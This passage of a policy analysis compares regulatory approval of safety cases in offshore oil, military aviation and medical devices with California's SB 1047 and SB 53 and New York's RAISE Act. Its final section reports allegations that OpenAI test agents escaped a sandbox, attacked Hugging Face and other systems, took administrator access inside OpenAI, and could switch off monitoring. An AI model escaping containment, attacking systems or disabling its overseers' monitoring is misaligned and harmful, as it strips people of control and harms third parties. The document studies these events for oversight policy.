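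The same guidance calls the safety case an "approval tool", and NOPSEMA's *Offshore petroleum safety case approvals* (2023) refers to the agency's decision to "approve or reject" a case. If the regulator does not distinguish acceptance from approval, the public is unlikely to do so. The operator's legal duties matter more than the wording. An Australian operator must take all reasonably practicable steps to make its facility safe, and NOPSEMA's acceptance does not remove that duty.

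Legal duties do not stop people from trusting an official decision too much. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides its staff on how far companies must reduce risk, acknowledges that people increasingly rely on regulators for reassurance. Professionals can rely on them too. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, a public inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the materials for the outer walls had thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. The local council had certified the finished work. Parliament responded by requiring approval from a new body, the Building Safety Regulator, before anyone builds a tall block of flats. The regulator's fundamental principles nevertheless include that those who create a risk take responsibility for controlling it (Building Safety Regulator, 2023).

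### Deepwater Horizon: the approved spill plan

Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the Minerals Management Service, then the American offshore regulator, had approved BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses and seals among the animals a spill might harm, though neither lives there. It also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. The presidential commission on the disaster reported in 2011 that the plans of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were almost identical to BP's, and that three of them also mentioned walruses.

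BP had told the MMS that it could respond to a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. The government estimated that the well released about 62,000 barrels a day at its peak. BP took 87 days to stop the flow, and skimming vessels recovered only about 3% of the oil.

These plans fit the critics' description of companies that write for the regulator. Five rivals submitted nearly the same document, presumably because they knew it would pass. But the MMS cannot have read the plans carefully or tested their claims, since an attentive reader would have questioned the references to walruses. The agency also collected the government's oil revenue, and Britain's Department of Energy had lost its safety role over a similar conflict of interest. Without a review, BP would have had even less reason to write a serious plan. The approval did not cause the blowout, and its main fault was that the MMS approved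 the plan without checking it.

### Montara: a weak programme and missing caps

On 21 August 2009 a well in the Montara field, in the Timor Sea, blew out and leaked oil and gas for more than ten weeks. Barton, in *Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Face New Compliance Measures*, calls it the worst uncontrolled release of its kind in the history of Australia's offshore industry. The operator, a subsidiary of the Thai oil company PTTEP, had botched the cementing at the bottom of the well in March and had not tested it properly. It had also installed only one of two planned pressure caps, and removed it shortly before the blowout.

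The Northern Territory's resources department had approved the company's plans for the well. A commission of inquiry under David Borthwick, a former senior civil servant, found that the department should not have approved the drilling programme in July 2009, because the programme fell short of sensible oilfield practice. The department had also supervised the company so lightly that it was unlikely to discover the poor work. Borthwick nevertheless concluded that the company's own failings were the direct cause of the blowout.

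Misplaced trust in an approval does not easily explain the missing cap, because a company that believed its approved plan made the well safe would have followed the plan. The department erred by accepting a weak programme and then not checking whether the company was carrying it out. The Australian government concluded that it needed a better regulator and set up NOPSEMA. The approval did not prevent the operator's prosecution, and in 2012 the operator pleaded guilty to four offences and paid a fine of A$510,000.

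### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody used

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 men on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently compiled the fleet's safety case, which should have identified this danger but did not.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, having flown for more than 30 years. BAE handed over the case with about 40% of the hazards still marked open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, which the Ministry of Defence had hired as an independent adviser, failed to check the work properly before supporting it.

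Haddon-Cave's criticisms apply to many safety cases outside the air force. He complained that the documents were too long, that consultants wrote them without enough help from the people who used the equipment, and that they then sat on a shelf. He suggested the name "risk case" to remind authors to look for danger rather than argue that everything was fine.

The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can be worthless, but it is weak evidence against approval by an outside regulator, because none was involved. The ministry operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and decided it was good enough. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, more practical safety cases and an independent regulator for military aviation, which the government set up in 2010.

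### Why accident figures do not settle the question

Studies that compare similar companies with and without approval would be more useful than individual disasters, but they are hard to find. The engineer Nancy Leveson reviewed the literature on safety cases in 2011 and found many opinions but little careful evaluation. The head of HSE's offshore division wrote in its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* in 2006 that incidents in British waters had fallen, and that he believed the 1992 safety case rules had played a significant part. But he was judging his own agency's work, and Britain had also made other changes after Piper Alpha, such as requiring emergency shutdown valves on platforms.

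American medical devices allow a rough comparison, because the FDA, which regulates them, uses two procedures. It gives full approval only after examining evidence that a device is safe and effective. Most devices go through a lighter procedure, in which the maker mainly has to show that the product resembles one already on sale. In 2011, Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen reported on 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had come through the lighter procedure and 21 (19%) had full approval.

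These figures don't show that full approval makes devices safer, because the FDA fully approves far fewer devices than it clears by the lighter procedure. In 2005 it fully approved 32 and cleared 3,148, so full approvals were about 1% of the total but accounted for 19% of the serious recalls. Nor do the figures show that approval made devices more dangerous, because the FDA reserves it for the riskiest ones, such as heart valves. Similar comparisons between industries have the same problem, since governments usually require approval where the danger is greatest.

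### When approval protects a company in court

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel needed emergency surgery, and he and his wife sued under New York law over the catheter's design and labelling. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the catheter's full FDA approval barred these claims.

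The ruling depended on the wording of a 1976 law that bars states from imposing requirements different from federal ones on medical devices. The court treated a successful lawsuit as such a requirement, because the maker would have to change its design to avoid another. After full approval, a company needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety. Patients may still sue a maker that departed from what the FDA approved. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device that went through the lighter procedure, in which the FDA had not examined safety in the same way.

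A year after *Riegel*, the court reached a different result for medicines. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost an arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. She argued that the label, which the FDA had approved, should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court let her keep her award because Congress had not barred such claims for drugs and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The two rulings suggest that approval protects a company most when Congress has overridden other law and the company cannot improve the product on its own.

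Legislators can decide in advance that following an approved plan is no defence against liability, as Congress did for oil spills when it required response plans in 1990. BP therefore could not use the MMS's approval as a defence, and in 2016 it settled civil claims by the federal and state governments for about $20 billion. Under British nuclear law, a licensed operator must compensate people injured by radiation from its site, up to a limit, even if it did everything that ONR required.

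An operator may lose its permission in court even after the regulator has accepted its plan. In September 2022 Australia's Federal Court set aside NOPSEMA's acceptance of Santos's environment plan for drilling at Barossa, a gas project north of Darwin. A Tiwi Islands elder had complained that Santos had not consulted his people. Mining Weekly's *NOPSEMA drafts consultation guidelines* reports that Santos lost its appeal. NOPSEMA then had to write clearer guidance on consultation.

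### What acceptance would mean for an AI developer

A regulator of frontier AI would probably know less about the models than their developers do, and would depend on them for many of its test results. It could accept a weak safety framework because it did not know what was missing. The developer could then show the acceptance to customers, investors and judges. This could happen without a licensing law. The US commerce secretary has described his department as working to "approve" a model. Such an informal approval may reassure the public without showing what the officials checked or what they would have refused.

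Leaving the framework to the developer repeats the weakness of the Nimrod safety case, which the same organisation commissioned and judged. Anthropic likewise decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Commercial pressure could affect that judgment even if everyone involved is honest. Even a regulator with limited expertise could reject a framework that left out an important test.

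A law could leave the developer fully liable after its framework is accepted. It could adopt the rule Congress used for spill plans, so that following an accepted framework is no defence if a model causes serious harm. It could also impose a general duty to take reasonable precautions, as Australia does offshore, so that a developer must act on a new danger it learns of even if its framework does not mention it. Developers would probably ask for legal protection in return for submitting to review, and the *Riegel* ruling shows how much that protection can be worth. Granting it would make the critics' argument much stronger.

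The regulator also does not have to tell developers how to test their models. In 2005 Britain dropped its specific requirement for offshore operators to calculate risks numerically. HSE still expected operators to explain in their safety cases why their method of assessing risk was appropriate, how they dealt with uncertainty and which further precautions they had considered. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer why its tests would reveal a dangerous capability and what result would make it hold the model back. Companies could pass with different tests, and could replace a test that had become too easy without waiting for a new regulation.

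Reviewing an argument takes more skill than checking a list. Cullen warned that a licensing body needs heavy investment in expertise, and the MMS showed that approval provides little assurance when the regulator does not examine the plan. Leveson pointed out that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An AI regulator could counter this by requiring developers to include the strongest evidence against their conclusions, and by having its own staff or outside specialists repeat the most important tests. It could then publish what it had examined, so that customers would not mistake acceptance of a framework for a judgment on every model released under it.

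## California's SB 1047 and the retreat from duties before release

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of frontier AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, but the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but does not forbid dangerous releases. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 and removed it in March 2026.

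### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the June draft, that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time.

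The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before a developer began training a covered model, the bill required it to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut the model down fully, and implement a written safety and security protocol, much like what developers now call a safety framework. The protocol had to specify how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could demand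 the full version.

A full shutdown meant stopping training and switching off every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running such a model.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation or compliance with the law, so the ban also covered most internal deployment.

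From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Each developer would also have had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. The first statement could have arrived as late as 30 days after the model's release.

SB 1047 was not a licence, because a developer could have gone ahead if the state did not respond. An attorney general who thought a release dangerous would have had to persuade a judge to stop it, much as the US workplace safety agency must when it wants to close a chemical plant. But the bill would have given developers a legal duty not to release a dangerous model, and the attorney general could have enforced that duty before anyone was hurt.

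### The drafts that came closer to a licence

An early draft of SB 1047 required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model, according to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), which opposed the bill. By June this had become an optional exemption for developers that could give reasonable assurance that a model would have no hazardous capability. CalChamber objected that nobody can test a model before it exists. The Assembly committee found the exemption confusing and removed it.

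The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 was stricter than the final bill in other ways. It barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. It created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to follow the agency's guidance and write protocols that met its criteria. An executive had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could order the developer to delete the model and its weights.

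Two weeks later the Assembly committee insisted in its analysis that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". Yet in the same analysis it proposed that, from January 2028, no developer could use or release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division. This was the closest SB 1047 came to a licence, because developers would have had to wait for the auditor before releasing a model, just as the operator of an offshore platform has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case.

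Even so, the developer would have chosen the auditor, and the state could have controlled the decision only indirectly, by accrediting auditors. The final text kept a yearly audit but dropped the certificate.

The committee also replaced the duty not to start training with a general duty to take reasonable measures against critical harm. In return, it prohibited developers outright from releasing a dangerous model, because it worried that the June wording, which required them to "refrain" from release, only obliged them to try.

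### What the August amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill again in August, after companies and open-source developers objected to it. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its work on computing thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a board enlarged from five members to nine.

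The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that trained a model without any protocol could therefore have avoided a fine if no harm or imminent threat resulted. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have been as high as $100 million.

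The amendments required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen. Reasonable care is the usual standard in American negligence law. It depends on the company's conduct, so a developer could meet it and still release a model that later caused a disaster. The amendments also removed the perjury penalty and let developers choose specific tests after training instead of before.

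The amendments weakened fines more than the state's power to stop a release. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, and although the bill no longer mentioned deletion or full shutdown, a court could grant any relief it thought appropriate. The June text had allowed injunctions only after harm or under an imminent threat, and the final text dropped this condition. The change may have made little difference in practice because, as Calvin notes, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

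The amendments also strengthened the bill in some respects. They required developers to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier draft would have had them send only to the Division. They also made the rules for auditors binding.

### Companies and academics divide

Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In a letter that August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists his remaining concerns, including that the rules on audits and the powers of the Government Operations Agency still allowed some enforcement before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought prescriptive rules were too inflexible for such a young technology. Yet in its policy, it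 now recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate national security risks and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta, which let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly.

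Meta's concern had a technical basis. Under the June draft, a developer remained responsible for versions of its model that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the threshold for a new model. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of all such versions. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one for every 65 million in the original training data, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The final bill required reasonable care instead of a guarantee, but a developer that had published its model's weights still could not prevent or undo such changes.

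Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In a joint letter, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had also founded an AI company, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open-source work. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The two sides disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and about whether a developer could foresee what other people would do with its model.

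### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any such law should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

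Newsom remained open to regulation, even by California alone. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences.

The objection about size was reasonable, but it supported a broader law at least as well as a veto. The objection about high-risk settings was weaker against this bill. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, and its developer has to deal with that danger before knowing who the users will be.

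CalChamber welcomed the veto, saying that safety rules were critical but that this bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at risk. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to design a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice.

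*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. Its main recommendation was transparency, under the motto "trust but verify". It called for developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and for governments to collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. It did not call for official approval of models before release, but it warned that policymakers should not wait for harm to occur before acting, and that capabilities had advanced quickly since the veto.

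Wiener built SB 53 largely on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53, mostly as the law firm Cooley describes it in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Duty or power | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
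| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Mostly kept |
| Safety plan | Put a protocol into effect before training, and publish a redacted copy | Publish a framework and follow it | Softened |
| Full shutdown | Be able to carry one out before training begins | No such duty | Dropped |
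| Assessment before release | Assess the risk and keep test records that others can repeat | Publish a summary of the assessment by the time of release | Softened |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Dropped |
| Internal use at unreasonable risk | Forbidden, except for training and evaluation | Send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months | Softened |
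| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Mostly softened |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Mostly kept |
| Computing clusters | Identify large customers and be able to cut them off | No such duty | Dropped |
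| Injunction | The attorney general may ask for one | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Largest fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | Lower, but easier to impose |

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for singling out large models. The working group had given him some grounds for accepting the threshold, since it considered computing power the most attractive measure of its kind, preferably combined with others. But small, specialised models of the sort that worried him in 2024 fall outside SB 53, as they would have under SB 1047. The new law differs mainly in what it requires of developers.

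SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework even if nobody is in danger. Later amendments mostly made the bill less strict. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. The state may therefore never learn of a near miss, which nuclear and offshore regulators treat as a warning.

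### New York removes its ban

On 12 June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Under the bill, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) classifies this ban as strict liability, meaning that a developer could violate it without being careless, and treats it as one of the bill's main differences from SB 53.

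Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with the ban still in its text, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called the act's duties to install safeguards and hold back any model that lacks them "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

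But Hochul had signed the act only on condition that lawmakers amend it, Cooley reports. On 27 March 2026, 98 days after first signing the act, she signed the amended version, which removed the ban. It also dropped the yearly independent audit and the special protection for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

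New York's new text adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered the threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This widened the range of disasters that developers must write about, but the new text also removed the rule against releasing a model that might cause one. Large developers must also file a statement with the state before operating there, but it mainly identifies the company and its owners.

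### Immature science or a lost power

The retreat was sensible if nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to justify a ban on releasing a model. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act said how likely a catastrophe had to be before the risk became unreasonable, and researchers had no agreed test for this. A judge would have had to decide between experts who disagreed. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly improved. Disclosure laws are meant to gather the missing evidence without blocking useful models in the meantime.

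On the other reading, the two states gave up the only provisions that could have stopped a release. After the veto, Wiener complained in a statement quoted by The Verge that AI companies faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. SB 53 has since imposed some, but a developer can still legally release a new model that it has truthfully reported to be dangerous, as long as it follows its published framework. If the release would violate the framework, the developer can rewrite the framework first, as Anthropic did with its 2024 pledge.

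OpenAI's Astra model may have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. If SB 1047 had been in force, the attorney general could have demanded the full safety protocol and asked a court to block the release. OpenAI would then have had to argue before a judge that its safeguards made the risk reasonable, and it might well have won.

Immature science also explains only part of what California dropped. It is a good reason not to make developers specify their tests before training, and a fair reason to hesitate over a ban that depends on the size of a risk. It is a poor reason to drop the shutdown duty, since a company can build and rehearse a way to switch off its own model without knowing how dangerous the model is. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own protocol without measuring the risk of catastrophe, as a third party already does at Anthropic. Cost and the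 shortage of qualified auditors are better arguments against a compulsory audit. California has returned to that problem with SB 813, which would have a state agency designate expert AI auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*.

SB 1047's ban might have been hard to enforce. The attorney general would have had to show that a risk was unreasonable, so scientific uncertainty would have favoured the developer. Under a licensing system, the same uncertainty counts against the applicant, as it did at Tsuruga 2.

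## How disclosure-only AI laws are enforced

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can fine a large AI developer if he shows that it failed to publish or report required information, made a misleading statement or broke its own safety framework. He does not have to prove that its model is dangerous. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI agents, the title page of his complaint cited two older laws, not SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the older laws let him ask a judge to change how the company works.

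### Who has to publish what

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is a copy of the enacted text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The act covers companies as soon as they start training a model that meets its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the developer's own later fine-tuning counts toward that threshold. The $500 million revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" includes affiliates' revenue.

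Only large developers need a framework. It must describe their approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protections, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must cover basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in it. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature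 analysis.

Developers send their 15-day reports of "critical safety incidents" to the same office, but they send 24-hour warnings of imminent danger to a suitable authority, such as the police. The act defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act limits that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

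SB 53 requires a developer to report one kind of incident even if it harms nobody: a model deceiving the developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer need not report this if it happened during an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the law does not empower it to order a developer to act on them.

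The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, so some people who test models may have to rely on other laws.

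### Which breaches the state can prove

Some breaches are visible on a company's website. For others, the state needs records that only the company has.

| Possible breach | What the attorney general must show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| No framework, or one that omits a required topic | The law covers the company, and the document or topic is missing | Mostly on the company's website |
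| No transparency report | The company released a new or substantially modified model without one | Mostly on the company's website |
| Late or missing incident report | The event met the legal definition, and the company missed the deadline after discovering it | Mostly inside the company |
| False or misleading statement | The statement was materially wrong, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not apply | Public statements and internal records |
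| Departure from the framework | The framework required something that the company did not do | Mostly inside the company |

SB 53 gives the state no inspectors and no routine right to enter a laboratory. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under his general powers, and a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. His office is also hiring more AI experts, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. But he first has to suspect a violation, so he depends heavily on whistleblowers, journalists and the companies' own reports.

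Even with a company's records, California's attorney general may find it hard to show that the company broke a loosely worded promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and said that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

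Under SB 53, the developer decides what an ambiguous passage in its framework means, and a judge may consider the question much later. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, could settle an ambiguity in a licence condition before the reactor started.

A weak framework may still comply with the act if it is honest. For example, the act requires a developer to describe its approach to outside testing but does not require any outside testing. A company could write that it uses outside testers when it thinks they would help, then never use them because it decides they wouldn't. The legislature declared in the act's opening findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a legal duty.

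SB 53 can punish a developer that makes ambitious safety commitments while leaving a more careless one alone. Suppose one company promises an outside test before every release and once forgets to arrange it, while a rival makes no such promise and never tests. Only the first company has broken the law, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

Once every large developer has to publish a framework covering the same ten topics, customers, investors and researchers can compare the frameworks, and a company with an obviously thin one may be embarrassed into improving it. The duty to follow the framework also makes it riskier to abandon a promise quietly. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and the state still cannot require a better plan.

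### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can seek it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it does not.

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure is an unaudited projection from recent sales. At that rate, about $124,000 a minute, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the same fine equals about 17.5 hours of revenue, or 0.2% of the annual total.

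Delaying a model's release can cost a company more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about $1.25 billion a week. If a one-week delay cost it 1% of that, it would lose $12.5 million. One maximum fine would be smaller than that loss even if the company were certain to pay it. The state would have to prove 13 serious violations for the fines to exceed the loss, and SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. A public finding that the company lied about catastrophic risk might hurt it more than the fine, especially if it wanted to sell shares.

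SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, and does not say that a court could hold back a model. An employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can ask a court for a temporary order, and the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The order stays in force during an appeal. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a legal commentary, describes whistleblowers' relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees.

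The state may be able to get an injunction against a developer that breaches SB 53 by using California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" includes breaking other laws, the attorney general could argue that a breach of SB 53 is also unfair competition. LawAI, a research institute, expects the state to enforce AB 2013 this way, since that Californian law on disclosing training data has no enforcement clause. A developer could object that the legislature chose fines as the remedy for breaking SB 53, but the state could answer that it expressly preserves remedies under existing law.

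Even if the state won that argument, a court would probably order the company to do what SB 53 requires, such as publish a report or follow its own framework. An order to follow the framework would not prevent a dangerous release that the framework allowed.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models. The agents, programs that use a model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had gained access to five customer datasets and that its investigation suggested they were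 trying to get the test answers.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Less than seven weeks later, he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit allows for 100 more defendants, whom the state has not yet named.

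The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and behaved unpredictably, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them. The state also alleges that OpenAI tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were using other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

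According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state accuses the agents of reaching non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Another group of agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

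OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The larger number comes from the company and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, International Business Times UK notes. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

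Even if every allegation is true, SB 53 might have required OpenAI to report few of these incidents. The complaint mentions no deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack, and the damage would have to be enormous to count as a catastrophe. The state could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. It would then have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI might reply that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour.

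A disclosure from October comes closer to meeting the definition. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

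The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. International Business Times UK describes the same two claims. The unfair competition claim relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

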